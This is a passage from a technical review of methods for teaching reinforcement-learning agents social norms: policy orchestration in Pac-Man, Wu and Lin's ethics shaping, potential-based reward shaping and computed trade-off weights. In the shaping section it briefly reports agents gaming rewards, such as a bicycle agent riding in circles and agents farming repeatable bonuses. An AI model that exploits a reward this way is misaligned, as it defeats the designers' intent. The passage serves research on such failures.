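| Eating a ghost | +200 | −970.59 | −930 |
| Losing | −500 | −234.34 | −225 |

Over 100 games, the reward policy averaged 1,675.86 points, with a best game of 2,144. The maximum score is at most 2,170. The norm policy averaged 1,268.52 points and ate 0.03 ghosts per game. A player who eats no ghosts can score at most 1,370. The norm policy was within about 100 points of that limit, so an orchestrator has little room to improve on it while obeying the norm. A harder test would use demonstrators who keep the norm but play badly.

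For each of many trade-off weights, the researchers then trained the orchestrator for 100 games and tested it on another 100. At weights up to 0.215 the agent ate many ghosts, and above 0.22 it ate almost none. No weight produced an intermediate number, because every ghost counts the same as any other in each of the two rewards, so eating any of them stops being worthwhile at about the same weight.

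At moderate weights, the orchestrator learned to use the reward policy until Pac-Man ate a capsule, switch to the norm policy while any ghost was edible, and switch back when the effect wore off. This makes sense because the agent can only break the norm when a ghost is edible. Noothigattu, Bouneffouf and colleagues (2019) report the same figures, with no further experiments, in *Teaching AI Agents Ethical Values Using Reinforcement Learning and Policy Orchestration*, a shorter account of an article in an IBM journal. They add that this switching pattern appears at weights above the tipping point.

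### Why the tipping point lies near 0.22

Much of this result follows from arithmetic. Ignore the values of later states and ask when eating one ghost stops paying. It earns 200 in task reward and loses 930 in norm reward, so the two cancel when

$$(1-\lambda)\cdot 200 = \lambda \cdot 930, \qquad \lambda = \frac{200}{1130} \approx 0.18$$

The observed tipping point is somewhat higher. At a weight of 0.215 to 0.22, the orchestrator behaves as though a ghost were worth about 255 to 262 points.

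The one-step sum leaves out several things that could explain the difference. Eating a ghost also changes the next state, and therefore the output of both value functions. The orchestrator compares whole policies, so anything else the reward policy does better, such as clearing dots faster, also counts in its favor. The straight-line fit in line 9 averages over many positions at the same distance from a ghost. Noothigattu and colleagues did not measure these effects separately.

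The threshold also depends on the size of the learned penalty, which inverse reinforcement learning estimates poorly. Noothigattu and colleagues tested the method on games played by the reward policy, whose true rewards they knew. After the same rescaling, the recovered weights are about +2 for a dot (true value +10), +122 for winning (+500), +249 for a ghost (+200) and −837 for losing (−500). They regard the two sets as almost equivalent because they lead to nearly the same best policy. But the effect of a trade-off weight depends on the size of the recovered rewards, so it matters that the method undervalued a dot about fivefold.

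The same problem affects the norm reward. If the 1,000-point penalty came on top of the usual 200 points, the demonstrator lost a net 800 points for each ghost. Recovering its rewards exactly and rescaling them would give a penalty of about 535 and move the one-step balance from 0.18 to 0.27. A designer who chose 0.22 would then get an agent that eats ghosts. The weight is meaningful only relative to the learned reward it multiplies, so a designer has to find the tipping point again whenever the norm reward changes.

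### Values that assume one policy stays in control

The next-state values in line 8 are wrong in principle. $V^R$ is the expected return if the reward policy makes every later decision, and $V^C$ is the expected return if the norm policy does. But the orchestrator switches between the two policies, so neither condition holds.

Suppose, with an invented discount factor of 0.9, that an edible ghost stands next to Pac-Man and will still be there one step later. Set the trade-off weight to 0.1, low enough that eating the ghost should pay:

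- The reward policy would eat the ghost now, for a signal of $0.9 \cdot 200 - 0.1 \cdot 930 = 87$.
- The norm policy would wait. $V^R$ counts on eating the ghost at the next step, which is worth 180 today, while $V^C$ counts on never eating it. The signal is $0.9 \cdot 180 + 0.1 \cdot 0 = 162$.

Waiting has the higher signal, so the norm policy acts. If the ghost is still there at the next step, the comparison comes out the same way. The agent keeps putting off eating the ghost, which the signal treats as certain to happen, and passes up 200 points that are worth taking under its own weights. In this example the tipping point would fall from 0.18 to about 0.02. The observed tipping point is above 0.18, so other effects must have outweighed this one in the actual game, where ghosts keep moving and soon stop being edible.

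Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning*, studied this mistake in agents that add up Q-values from several separately trained "advisors". They call it egocentric planning, because each advisor's values are calculated as if that advisor will choose all later actions. In their simplest example, an agent can reach either of two goals in one step. Each goal is worth 1, and reaching one ends the game. With a discount factor of 0.9, moving to a goal scores 1. Standing still scores 1.8, because each advisor contributes 0.9 for reaching its own goal on the next step. The agent therefore stands still forever, in a state that Laroche and colleagues call an attractor.

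The problem also appeared when the researchers trained agents on a simplified Pac-Man with one advisor for each possible fruit position. With egocentric planning and a discount factor of 0.9, the agent went to the middle of the maze and stayed there, moving only when a ghost came close. Lowering the discount factor to 0.4 fixed this, but the agent then became short-sighted and performed badly when the researchers added noise to the rewards.

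Their remedy is for each advisor to estimate its values under the combined policy that the agent actually follows. If every advisor sees the full state, this leads to the best policy for the combined reward, and in the maze it came close to the best score even with noise. Russell and Zimdars (2003) had reached a similar conclusion in *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. An agent that sums the Q-values of several learners behaves optimally if each learner uses Sarsa, which evaluates the actions the agent really takes, but suboptimally if each uses Q-learning, which assumes that later actions will be the best ones for that learner alone.

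Nobody seems to have applied this correction to an orchestrator with a norm policy. Doing so would make the norm policy's values depend on the reward policy and the trade-off weight. Changing either would mean relearning those values, so the two policies would no longer be easy to update separately.

Switching can also go wrong when one policy leaves the other in a bad state. In Pac-Man, the reward policy may take a detour to eat a capsule because it has learned that capsules let it eat ghosts for 200 points each. If the norm policy then takes over and doesn't eat the ghosts, the detour wastes a few steps. On a road, a reward policy might speed into a narrowing gap because it predicts that it can push through. The norm policy would then take over too late to stop safely, in a position that careful drivers never demonstrated.

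### What the record of switches explains

Noothigattu and colleagues most wanted a record of which policy acted. Their orchestrator provides one, and its rule is easy to read because it uses only two context features. The predicted difference between the two arms is a linear function of the distance to the nearest edible ghost, so it can change sign at most once. Apart from the randomness of Thompson sampling, the orchestrator can learn only to use one policy everywhere or to switch at a single distance, so the behavior it learned was one of very few possible.

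That simplicity comes from the designer's knowledge. Someone who includes the distance to edible ghosts in the context already knows that the norm is about eating ghosts, which the agent was supposed to learn from demonstrations. The features for inverse reinforcement learning also included the number of ghosts eaten. The researchers kept the context small to show the switching behaviour clearly, and they say that it could include many more features. With dozens of features, or a neural network in place of the straight line, it would be harder to tell why the orchestrator chose one policy over the other.

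Knowing which policy acted doesn't explain the move, because the norm policy also collects dots and plays to win. In many of the 40 frames the norm policy controlled, the reward policy might have made the same move. Recording the move each policy would make at every step would help, since only the steps where they disagree show the norm's effect.

### Later orchestrators

*Making Human-Like Trade-offs in Constrained Environments by Learning from Demonstrations* (Glazier, Loreggia and colleagues, 2021) compares three ways of combining policies. Unlike the Pac-Man orchestrator, none of them learns when to switch. The researchers trained the norm policy on the task reward minus learned penalties, so it already takes both the reward and the penalties into account.

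The "greedy" rule takes the action with the highest Q-value under either policy. Penalties can only lower a Q-value, so the highest one always comes from the reward policy and the norm has no effect. The second rule takes a weighted average of the two policies' action probabilities and samples an action from the result.

The third rule comes from multi-alternative decision field theory, a psychological model of choice. A student choosing lunch might think about taste for a moment, then health, then taste again, while a preference for each dish builds up. Likewise, the rule shifts attention at random between the reward policy and the norm policy, adding up preferences for each action until it selects one. The weight sets how often each policy gets attention.

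When the two policies disagree, people often choose a compromise, and this psychological model can do the same. Suppose the reward policy gives overtaking, following and stopping probabilities of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, and the norm policy gives them 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2. Following is second best for both. Any weighted average of the two policies gives following exactly 1/3 and gives at least one other action as much or more, so following is never the single most likely action. An orchestrator that hands control to one policy at a time has the same limitation. If each policy always takes its own top action, the agent never chooses following.

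Glazier and colleagues tested the rules on 100 random grids, where the agent lost 4 points per step and 50 per violation, gained 10 for reaching the goal, and had one action in ten fail. The psychological model produced shorter paths and fewer violations than the weighted average at every weight. This may be partly because the model acts less randomly. When all the weight is on one policy, the model always takes that policy's best action, while the averaging rule still draws at random from all the actions. Glazier and colleagues did not test an averaging rule that takes its top action.

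There is also no evidence yet of human-like trade-offs. The demonstrations came from a simulated agent that acted optimally under the penalties, so they contain none of the irrational compromises that the psychological model is meant to capture. Glazier and colleagues planned experiments with people and with learned orchestrators like the one for Pac-Man.

Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues (2022), in *Combining Fast and Slow Thinking for Human-like and Efficient Navigation*, built an agent for navigating constrained grids, with a component that chooses between a quick solver based on experience and a slower one that deliberates. As the agent gained experience, it relied more on the quick solver, which improved its decisions and saved computation. The component chooses only how much to deliberate, so it doesn't determine when a norm should take priority over the task.

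More recent work applies the idea of specialized components to language models. *Contextual Moral Value Alignment Through Context-Based Aggregation* (2024) trains separate models on moral values such as care and fairness, and uses another component to merge their answers according to a user's moral profile. *Enhancing Value Alignment of LLMs with Multi-agent system and Combinatorial Fusion* (2026) warns that merging answers from models with incompatible commitments can yield "diluted or incoherent answers". Its method breaks the answers into smaller pieces, scores each piece against five moral values and selects the best before merging. *Contextual Value Alignment via Multilayer Combinatorial Fusion* (Wu, Bouneffouf and Hsu, 2026) repeats the combining step over several layers and reports better results than single models or earlier ways of merging.

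These systems combine moral values but have no separate reward policy that pursues a task. Merging the models' answers also removes the feature that Noothigattu and colleagues valued most, the ability to see which model was responsible.

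## How can the frequency of human actions be turned into extra reward?

Training one policy on the sum of the task reward and a norm reward is simpler than using an orchestrator, which needs two trained policies and a third component that learns to choose between them. In Wu and Lin's method, ethics shaping, the norm reward is based on how often people take each action in each situation. The agent loses reward for doing what people almost never do and gains reward for doing what they nearly always do.

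### Reward shaping

Reward shaping means adding an extra reward $F$ to the task reward $R$, so that the agent learns from $R + F$. Designers have mostly used it to speed up learning. A robot that earns points only at a distant goal learns nothing until it reaches the goal by chance, and small rewards along the way can guide it there.

Extra rewards can also teach the wrong behaviour. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, recounts an experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm in which an agent learned to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. It earned a reward for riding towards the goal but lost nothing for riding away, so it rode in circles around its starting point. In Klassen's simpler example, each step costs 1 point and each step towards the goal earns a bonus of 3, so one step forward and one step back yield 2 − 1 = 1 point. By repeating this forever, the agent earns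 more than the 100 points for reaching the goal.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, identified a kind of extra reward that avoids this problem. In potential-based shaping, the designer gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and the agent receives the change in potential at every step:

$$F(s,a,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

With potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9 along the route, a step forward still earns 3 extra points, but a step back now loses 3, so going back and forth gains no extra reward. Over a whole path, the extra rewards cancel except for the potential of the starting state. The Q-value of every action in a state therefore falls by the same amount, $\Phi(s)$, so the best action stays the same. Ng and colleagues also proved that any other added reward may change which policy is best. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) extends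 the result to cases where the designer partly knows how the environment behaves.

This guarantee is no use for teaching norms. Suppose a robot's quickest route leads over a sleeping baby, and the designer gives the baby's square a potential of −5. With no discounting, the robot loses 5 points when it steps onto the square and gets them back when it steps off, so the quickest route is still the best one. A norm reward is meant to change which policy is best, so it cannot have this protection against side effects such as circling.

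### From counts to probabilities

Wu and Lin's method starts by estimating how likely people are to take each action. The formula comes from Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, in *Policy Shaping* (2013), who designed it for a teacher who watches an agent and labels its actions "right" or "wrong". Each label is correct with probability $C$. Let $\Delta$ be the number of "right" labels minus the number of "wrong" ones for an action. If right and wrong are equally likely at the start, the probability that the action is right is

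$$\frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

Griffith and colleagues then assume that each state has only one right action. An action can then be right only if all the others are wrong, which gives

$$\Pr\nolimits_H(a \mid s) \propto C^{\Delta_a} \prod_{j \neq a} (1-C)^{\Delta_j}$$

Here $\Delta_a$ is the count for action $a$ in state $s$, and the product runs over all the other actions.

Wu and Lin have records of what people did but no labels, so they count each recorded action as a "right" label. They then subtract the average count for that state, which gives rarely chosen actions negative counts, as if a teacher had marked them wrong. They set $C$ to 0.95. The resulting probabilities form a norm policy, which the agent never acts on directly.

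Suppose the robot can either cross the square where a baby is sleeping or go round it, and four recorded people all went round. The counts are 4 and 0, which become +2 and −2 after subtracting their mean. The formula gives going round a score of $0.95^2 \times 0.05^{-2} = 361$ and crossing a score of $1/361$. The odds in favour of going round are therefore $361^2 = 19^4$, or about 130,000 to 1, so the model gives it a probability of almost 1 after only four observations.

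Dividing one action's score by another's shows why:

$$\frac{\Pr_H(a \mid s)}{\Pr_H(b \mid s)} = \left(\frac{C}{1-C}\right)^{\Delta_a - \Delta_b}$$

Each extra person who chooses an action multiplies its odds by 19. Only the difference between the counts matters, not their proportions, so subtracting the average changes nothing. If 102 people walked round a table on the left and 98 on the right, the odds in favour of the left would again be 130,000 to 1, although nearly half the people went right. A lower confidence weakens the effect. With $C = 0.55$, the lowest value that Griffith and colleagues tested, a lead of four gives odds of only 2.2 to 1.

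The problem comes from assuming that only one action is right. Without that assumption, left and right would both count as right, and an action that nobody took would have a one-half probability of being right, meaning undecided. The assumption suits a teacher with one answer in mind, but norms usually permit several actions.

### A penalty, a bonus or nothing

Wu and Lin compare the norm policy with the agent's current policy. They calculate the agent's probabilities from its Q-values, with a temperature $\theta$ that sets how strongly the agent favours the better actions:

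$$\Pr\nolimits_Q(a \mid s) = \frac{e^{Q(s,a)/\theta}}{\sum_{a'} e^{Q(s,a')/\theta}}$$

Let $D$ be the KL divergence $\mathrm{KL}(\Pr_Q \,\|\, \Pr_H)$ between the two policies in the current state. The norm reward for an action is then

$$H(s,a) = \begin{cases} -c_n D & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a \mid s) > \Pr_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a \mid s) < \tau_n \\ +c_p D & \text{if } \Pr_Q(a \mid s) < \Pr_H(a \mid s) \text{ and } \Pr_H(a \mid s) > \tau_p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

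The threshold $\tau_n$ is close to zero and $\tau_p$ is high, so the agent receives a penalty when it favours an action that people almost never take, such as pushing into a queue. It receives a bonus for an action that people nearly always take and that it has been neglecting, such as stopping to help an injured person. Actions with frequencies in between are treated as depending on taste or the task, and they leave the reward unchanged. The trade-off weights $c_n$ and $c_p$ let the designer set the importance of penalties and bonuses separately.

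In a state that no recorded person visited, every count is zero and all actions are equally probable. Neither threshold is crossed, so the agent follows the task reward alone.

The norm reward also changes as the agent learns. In the baby example, crossing incurs a penalty and going round earns a bonus. If both weights are 0.5, the gap between the two rewards equals $D$:

| Agent's probability of crossing | Gap in norm reward |
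|---|---|
| 90% | 10.3 |
| 50% | 5.2 |
| 10% | 0.85 |
| 1% | 0.06 |

The incentive to go round weakens as the agent's behavior becomes more like people's. If crossing saves two steps, worth 2 points, and we ignore everything after this move, an agent that drew its actions from $\Pr_Q$ at a temperature of 1 would end up crossing about 30% of the time. Weights ten times as large would reduce this to about 6%. If the gap stayed fixed at 10.3, the agent would cross about once in 4,000 times.

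This problem affects Wu and Lin's agents less because they usually take the action with the highest Q-value and only occasionally explore at random. In the example, such an agent would go round as long as the shortcut was worth less than 5.2 points, the gap when both actions are equally likely. But a reward that depends on the agent's own policy makes the trade-off hard to predict, and the usual guarantees for reinforcement learning assume a fixed reward.

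An agent can collect a bonus every time it returns to the same state, just as the bicycle could collect its reward by circling. Fading the bonus makes this less worthwhile.

### Three simulated tests

Wu and Lin compared Sarsa agents trained with and without ethics shaping. They tried different settings, including trade-off weights, and reported the best performance for each method. The results show how well the agents can perform with well-chosen weights, but not how hard those weights are to find.

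In *Grab a Milk*, a robot crosses a 10-by-10 room to fetch milk. It earns 20 points for reaching the milk and loses 1 for every other step. The room contains 16 babies, five of them crying. Entering a crying baby's square soothes the baby and entering a quiet baby's square hurts it, but the task reward doesn't count either outcome. The simulated people wandered at random, but with probability 0.95 they avoided quiet babies and soothed any crying baby next to them.

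Averaged over 1,000 runs, the agent trained with ethics shaping hurt fewer babies and soothed more than the ordinary agent did. In a separate set of 150 runs, it learned the task about as quickly. It also soothed more babies than the simulated people, who helped only those they happened to pass. The agent's Q-values carried the bonus back to earlier squares, so it learned to plan a route past the crying babies. An orchestrator that switches to a norm policy only when a baby is close would not plan ahead in this way. The room is an easy test, though, because it has 48,620 shortest routes, so an agent can often respect the norm while losing little task reward.

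In *Driving and Avoiding*, the task and the norm conflict more. A car travels faster than the traffic on a five-lane road, where injured cats lie in some lanes. It loses 20 points for a collision and gains 0.5 for driving straight. The simulated drivers gave avoiding cats priority over avoiding other cars. Over 150 runs, ethics shaping greatly reduced the number of cats hit, with no significant change in task reward or collisions.

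In *Driving and Rescuing*, elderly people with dementia are trapped in the traffic, and the car can pick them up by driving through their position. This is harder than avoiding cats because there are several ways to avoid a cat but only one to reach a person. Over 150 runs, the agent with ethics shaping rescued many more people than the ordinary agent and had about as many collisions. Its task reward was slightly lower, which Wu and Lin attribute to the lane changes that rescues require.

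The programs that produced the "human" data followed the same rules that Wu and Lin used to score the agents. The tests therefore show that ethics shaping can teach an agent a rule that is present in the data, but not that data from real people contain the rule. Wu and Lin also compared ethics shaping only with an agent that had no norms, a weakness that Vishwanath and colleagues found throughout this literature. A cloned policy or a hand-written penalty would have been a stronger baseline.

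Averages can also hide bad episodes. In *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026) trained agents in a survival game under hand-written norms, such as not killing harmless animals. Four training methods produced similar average returns and violations. But among agents with similar returns, those trained on a weighted sum of task reward and penalties averaged 2.20 violations in their worst tenth of episodes, compared with 1.04 for those trained to keep each episode within a limit of one. Ethics shaping also adds its penalties to the task reward, and Wu and Lin reported only averages.

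### Rare is not the same as wrong

An action may be rare in human demonstrations because it is forbidden or because it is pointless. To tell these cases apart, Wu and Lin rely on recording people with many different goals.

The count formula weakens this safeguard because it turns small leads into near-certainty. A person wandering at random will, by chance, use some exits more often than others. After 400 visits to a square with four equally likely exits, the counts for any two exits will differ by about 11 on average. The formula turns that difference into odds of more than 100 trillion to 1, so the agent would lose points for using an ordinary exit. Wu and Lin do not report how many records they used, but any such false norms did not stop their robot from learning to fetch the milk. Plain proportions would remove the problem, since four exits with about 100 uses each would all look normal.

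Common behaviour can also be wrong. Chaput, Boissier and Guillermin (2023), in *Adaptive reinforcement learning of multi-agent ethically-aligned behaviours*, point out that people drive too fast and act out of spite or jealousy. They suggest that an outsider, such as a regulator or an ethicist, should examine the data. The formula strengthens this objection because, if 60 of 100 recorded drivers speed, it treats speeding as almost certainly the right action. The agent would then earn a bonus for speeding and could lose points for keeping to the limit. Wu and Lin's assumption that most people behave ethically therefore has to hold in each situation, not just overall.

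Chaput and colleagues also expect that a change in norms would require a new data set and training from scratch. Wu and Lin had proposed keeping a queue of records for each state, so that new observations gradually replace old ones and an outdated norm loses its penalty. They did not test this, and it would work only if the agent kept learning after deployment. Chaput and colleagues do credit the method with keeping the norm part mostly independent of the task, so a designer with a new task has to write only a new task reward.

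Griffith and colleagues intended their formula as an alternative to reward shaping. They argue that a label such as "right" indicates which action is best, and that turning it into points requires an arbitrary choice of scale. Their method combines the formula's probabilities directly with the agent's. In a small Pac-Man game with frequent and accurate feedback, it scored 0.77 on their learning measure and reward shaping scored 0.54, where 0 is no improvement over an agent without feedback and 1 is the maximum. When the simulated teacher labelled only a tenth of the actions, reward shaping did worse than no feedback (−0.47), while their method did about as well as an agent without feedback. These labels were meant to help the agent do its task, so the results don't show which approach is better for norms that conflict with the task. But the arbitrary scale remains a problem in ethics shaping,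 where the designer has to choose $c_n$ and $c_p$.

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (2021) found reward shaping less effective than changing action probabilities at preventing immoral actions, but notes that shaping can take into account what an action led to. Ethics shaping doesn't use this potential advantage, because its norm reward depends only on the state and the action. If people often do something that is usually harmless but occasionally causes harm, the agent receives the same norm reward for doing it whether or not harm results.

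### Later work

*MORAL* (2022) describes ethics shaping as similar in motivation to its own method, which also combines rewards rather than policies. *MORAL* infers the rewards from demonstrations by inverse reinforcement learning instead of counting actions. It also learns the trade-off between the rewards by asking for feedback during training, whereas Wu and Lin set it by hand.

Dubey, Dailisan and Mahajan (2025), in *Addressing Moral Uncertainty using Large Language Models for Ethical Decision-Making*, used versions of two of Wu and Lin's tasks to compare sources of norm reward. They first trained an agent on the task alone. They then trained it further on a norm reward, with a KL penalty for departing from the policy it had already learned, so that it would not forget the task. The norm reward came from one of two sources:

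- A simulated person, a program that followed the norms with some randomness. The agent's reward was the probability that this program would take the same action.
- A language model, GPT-4o-mini, which rated the possible actions from five ethical perspectives, such as care ethics and duty-based ethics. The researchers combined the ratings into one reward for each action.

They also trained an agent from the start on the task reward plus hand-written norm rewards.

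In the milk task, now on an 8-by-8 grid with 11 babies, simple hand-written rewards worked best, adding 1 for each crying baby and subtracting 1 for each sleeping one. The language model came second, ahead of the simulated person. Because the model reasoned badly about space, it sometimes directed the robot through a sleeping baby's square, even after its output had stated that this was wrong.

In the rescue task, the agent trained on hand-written rewards, which gave 400 points for each rescue and 20 for staying in lane, rescued the most people but changed lanes and crashed excessively. The agent trained on the simulated person's probabilities rescued about 10 people per episode, with about four collisions. The agent trained on the language model's ratings rescued more people than that and kept its driving skills better. Both of these agents had more collisions than the agent trained only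 on the task, whereas Wu and Lin had found little difference.

This tests ethics shaping only indirectly, because Dubey and colleagues' reward from the simulated person uses neither the count formula nor the thresholds. That reward is also never negative, so a forbidden action earns almost none of it. The human data again came from a program that followed hand-written rules, and the researchers leave tests with real people to future work.

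## How is the weight between task reward and norm reward chosen?

A designer who adds a norm reward to the task reward must decide how much task reward the agent should give up to avoid one norm violation. Noothigattu and colleagues tried many trade-off weights on their Pac-Man agent, and Wu and Lin reported the settings that worked best. Other researchers compute the weight, learn it from people's choices, or try to copy the compromises people make.

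Suppose a delivery robot can take two routes. The first is worth 10 points of task reward but is certain to violate a norm once, and the second is worth 7 points and violates no norm. If the robot loses $w$ points for each violation, where $w$ is the trade-off weight, the first route is worth $10 - w$ overall, so the robot takes the second when $w$ exceeds 3.

Now suppose the first route leads to a violation only one time in ten. Its expected value is $10 - 0.1w$, and the weight must exceed 30. In general, the weight has to exceed

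$$\frac{\text{task reward given up by keeping the norm}}{\text{expected violations avoided}}$$

Preventing a rarer violation requires a larger weight. A robot with a weight just above 30 would also give up 30 points of task reward elsewhere to avoid one certain violation.

(The weight $\lambda$ in the Pac-Man experiment ran from 0 to 1 and reduced the task reward as it grew. It corresponds to $w = \lambda/(1-\lambda)$, so the tipping point of 0.22 becomes about 0.28.)

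### Computing a weight that is large enough

Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar (2021), in *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Designing Ethical Environments*, showed how to calculate such a weight for a whole environment, using a procedure they call ethical embedding. It starts from three rewards: the task reward $R_0$, a penalty $R_N$ for breaking norms, and a bonus $R_E$ for praiseworthy acts. Each policy $\pi$ therefore has three values, $V_0^\pi$, $V_N^\pi$ and $V_E^\pi$.

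An ethical policy maximizes both $V_N$ and $V_E$. An ethical-optimal policy has the highest $V_0$ among the ethical policies, so it pursues the task only as far as it can without lowering $V_N$ or $V_E$.

The guarantee is that some finite weight $w_E$ makes every optimal policy for the combined reward

$$R_0 + w_E\,(R_N + R_E)$$

ethical-optimal. It holds if the environment has finitely many states and actions and at least one ethical policy exists. The proof extends the reasoning about the two routes. Every unethical policy falls short of an ethical one by some amount of norm value, so a large enough weight makes it the worse choice. A finite environment has only finitely many deterministic policies (those that always take the same action in the same state), so one weight is large enough to rule out all the unethical ones.

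To find that weight, the algorithm takes these steps:

1. Compute every policy that is best for some positive weight. For a fixed policy, the combined value $V_0 + w_E(V_N + V_E)$ is a straight line when plotted against the weight. The policies that matter are those whose line is the highest somewhere. Together they form part of what mathematicians call the convex hull.
2. Among these policies, pick the ones with the highest norm value in every state. These are the ethical-optimal policies.
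3. Find a weight at which the ethical-optimal policies beat all the others in every state. Each comparison is an inequality with one unknown, $w_E$.
4. Return the environment with the combined reward, in which an agent can learn by any ordinary method.

The first step takes most of the computing time. Ordinary value iteration, a standard way to calculate the best policy, keeps one value for each state. This step has to keep a set of value vectors for each state, because the weight is not yet known.

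### The litter game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues tested the procedure on a small game in which a piece of garbage blocks an agent's way. The agent gets 20 points at its goal and loses 1 point for each step before that. It can throw the garbage at another agent, which costs 10 points of norm reward, or push it into a bin, which earns 10. The first step of the algorithm leaves three policies:

| Policy | Task value | Penalty value | Bonus value | Best when the weight is |
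|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throw the garbage at the other agent | 4.67 | −10 | 0 | below 0.24 |
| Avoid throwing it at the other agent, but don't use the bin | 2.27 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 to 0.7 |
| Put it in the bin | 0.59 | 0 | 2.4 | above 0.7 |

Both boundaries follow from the formula for the two routes. Sparing the other agent gives up 2.40 points of task value to avoid a penalty of 10, so the first boundary is 2.40/10 = 0.24. Using the bin gives up another 1.68 points for a bonus worth 2.4, so the second is 1.68/2.4 = 0.7. The researchers set the weight to 0.71, just above the second boundary, and an agent trained by Q-learning learned to put the garbage in the bin on its way to the goal.

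The weight also depends on the discount factor. The task values in the table match a discount factor of 0.7 with arrival at the goal after three, four and five steps. With a factor of 0.9, the minimum weight is 0.3, and without discounting it is 0.1. A lower discount factor requires a larger weight here because the extra step delays the 20 points at the goal, which reduces their value more. A designer who changes the discount factor therefore has to recompute the weight.

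### What the guarantee assumes

In ethical embedding, the designer writes the norm reward, and no part of it comes from demonstrations. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues divide the problem into specifying the rewards and combining them, and they solve only the second part. If the designer forgets a norm, the agent will treat it as irrelevant.

A norm reward learned from demonstrations could replace the written one, but a sufficiently large weight would then enforce its mistakes too. In the Pac-Man experiment, the learned reward also gave points for eating dots and for winning. An agent that maximizes this reward before anything else follows the norm policy and uses the task reward only to break ties. Ethical embedding needs a norm reward that treats all acceptable behaviour equally, so it is important to separate the norm from the demonstrators' task.

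The guarantee also fails if no single policy does as well as possible on both the penalties and the bonuses. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (Dargasz, 2025) describes a robot that delivers packages across a narrow bridge. It should not push anyone into the river, and it should rescue people who have fallen in. If it can reach a drowning person only by pushing someone else off the bridge, every policy violates one of these obligations. Dargasz's robot is instead designed to use feedback from a moral judge, such as a group of stakeholders, to learn which obligation takes priority. In the prototype, a rule-based program provided this feedback.

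Requiring an ethical policy also causes difficulty when outcomes are uncertain, because such a policy has to avoid every avoidable violation, however unlikely. If a delivery robot can stay in its depot at no risk, and any trip carries a one-in-a-million chance of a violation, the ethical-optimal policy is to stay in the depot. A designer who finds this absurd wants to trade some risk of violation for task reward, and has to choose the weight on other grounds.

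With continuous actions, there may be no weight large enough to prevent every norm violation. Suppose driving slightly above a safe speed saves time in proportion to the excess, while the risk grows with the square of the excess. Whatever the weight on risk, the time saved outweighs the risk when the excess is small enough. A larger weight reduces the speeding but never eliminates it.

### More agents, more values, larger environments

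*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for designing ethical multi-agent environments* (Rodriguez-Soto, Lopez-Sanchez and Rodriguez-Aguilar, 2023) extends the guarantee to several agents that learn at the same time, each with its own task.

Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, allow several moral values, ranked in a strict order of importance. They count the agent's own task as a value, called achievement, and require at least one other value to rank above it. A policy is ethical if it does best on the top value, does best on the second value among the policies that tie for best on the first, and so on. This definition also resolves the bridge example, because the order determines which obligation gives way.

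They proved that some set of positive weights reproduces any such order in a finite environment. In one of their examples, an agent chooses among four actions, each with a score on three values. The third value matters most, then the first, then the second:

| Action | Scores on values 1, 2 and 3 | Total with weights 10, 1 and 100 | Total with weights 3, 1 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 4, −1 | −46 | 15 |
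| B | 1, −2, 8 | 808 | 33 |
| C | 4, 3, 8 | 843 | 47 |
| D | 5, 3, 2 | 253 | 26 |

Action C is the right choice under the stated order, and both sets of weights lead to it. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues use linear programming to find small weights, because they assume the designer pays for the rewards. In a simple driving scenario, a car trained by Q-learning with their weights acted in line with a ranking of safety, achievement and comfort. The algorithm handled environments with up to seven objectives and almost a million states in under five hours, but its running time grows exponentially with the number of values.

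*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) presents the method and shows that the car behaves differently when the designer reorders the values.

Large environments need a different approach because listing all the policies on the convex hull is infeasible. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) first uses deep reinforcement learning, which stores policies in neural networks, to train reference agents that always put the norm reward before the task reward. A binary search then repeatedly halves the range of candidate weights to look for a low weight that makes ordinary agents prefer the reference agents' behaviour. The researchers tested the method on a gathering game with more than $10^{64}$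 states, where agents learned to help the whole population survive.

In theory, any weight above the minimum works equally well, but in these experiments a weight that was too large could keep agents from learning their own tasks. One likely reason is that the norm reward then dominates the training signal, so differences in task reward have little effect on the network. The method also loses its formal guarantee with deep learning, because the networks may not find the best policy.

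### Recovering a norm reward with a discriminator

To drop the handwritten norm reward, Peschl (2021), in *Training for Implicit Norms in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, used adversarial inverse reinforcement learning. This technique trains two neural networks against each other. One is the agent's policy $\pi$. The other is a discriminator, which estimates the probability that a given action in a given state came from the demonstrations rather than from the agent:

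$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

The function $f$ is the part that the discriminator learns, and it becomes the norm reward. The agent in turn receives a reward for actions that the discriminator attributes to the demonstrators:

$$\log D(s,a) - \log\big(1 - D(s,a)\big) = f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$$

Suppose $e^{f}$ is 0.5 for helping a lost person. An agent that helps 10% of the time gets a reward of $\log(0.5/0.1)$, about 1.6, for helping, so it learns to help more often. An agent that helps 90% of the time gets about −0.6, so it learns to help less often. Training alternates between the two networks until the discriminator can no longer distinguish the agent from the demonstrators. At that point $D$ is one half everywhere, and $f$ equals the logarithm of the probability that a demonstrator takes the action.

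The result resembles Wu and Lin's norm reward, which also depends on how often people take each action. But a neural network can generalize to unrecorded situations and needs no table of counts or list of features. It also keeps the proportions, so an action that 60% of people take does not become nearly certain.

Peschl then trained an agent on a mixture of the two signals, with a trade-off weight $\lambda$ between 0 and 1:

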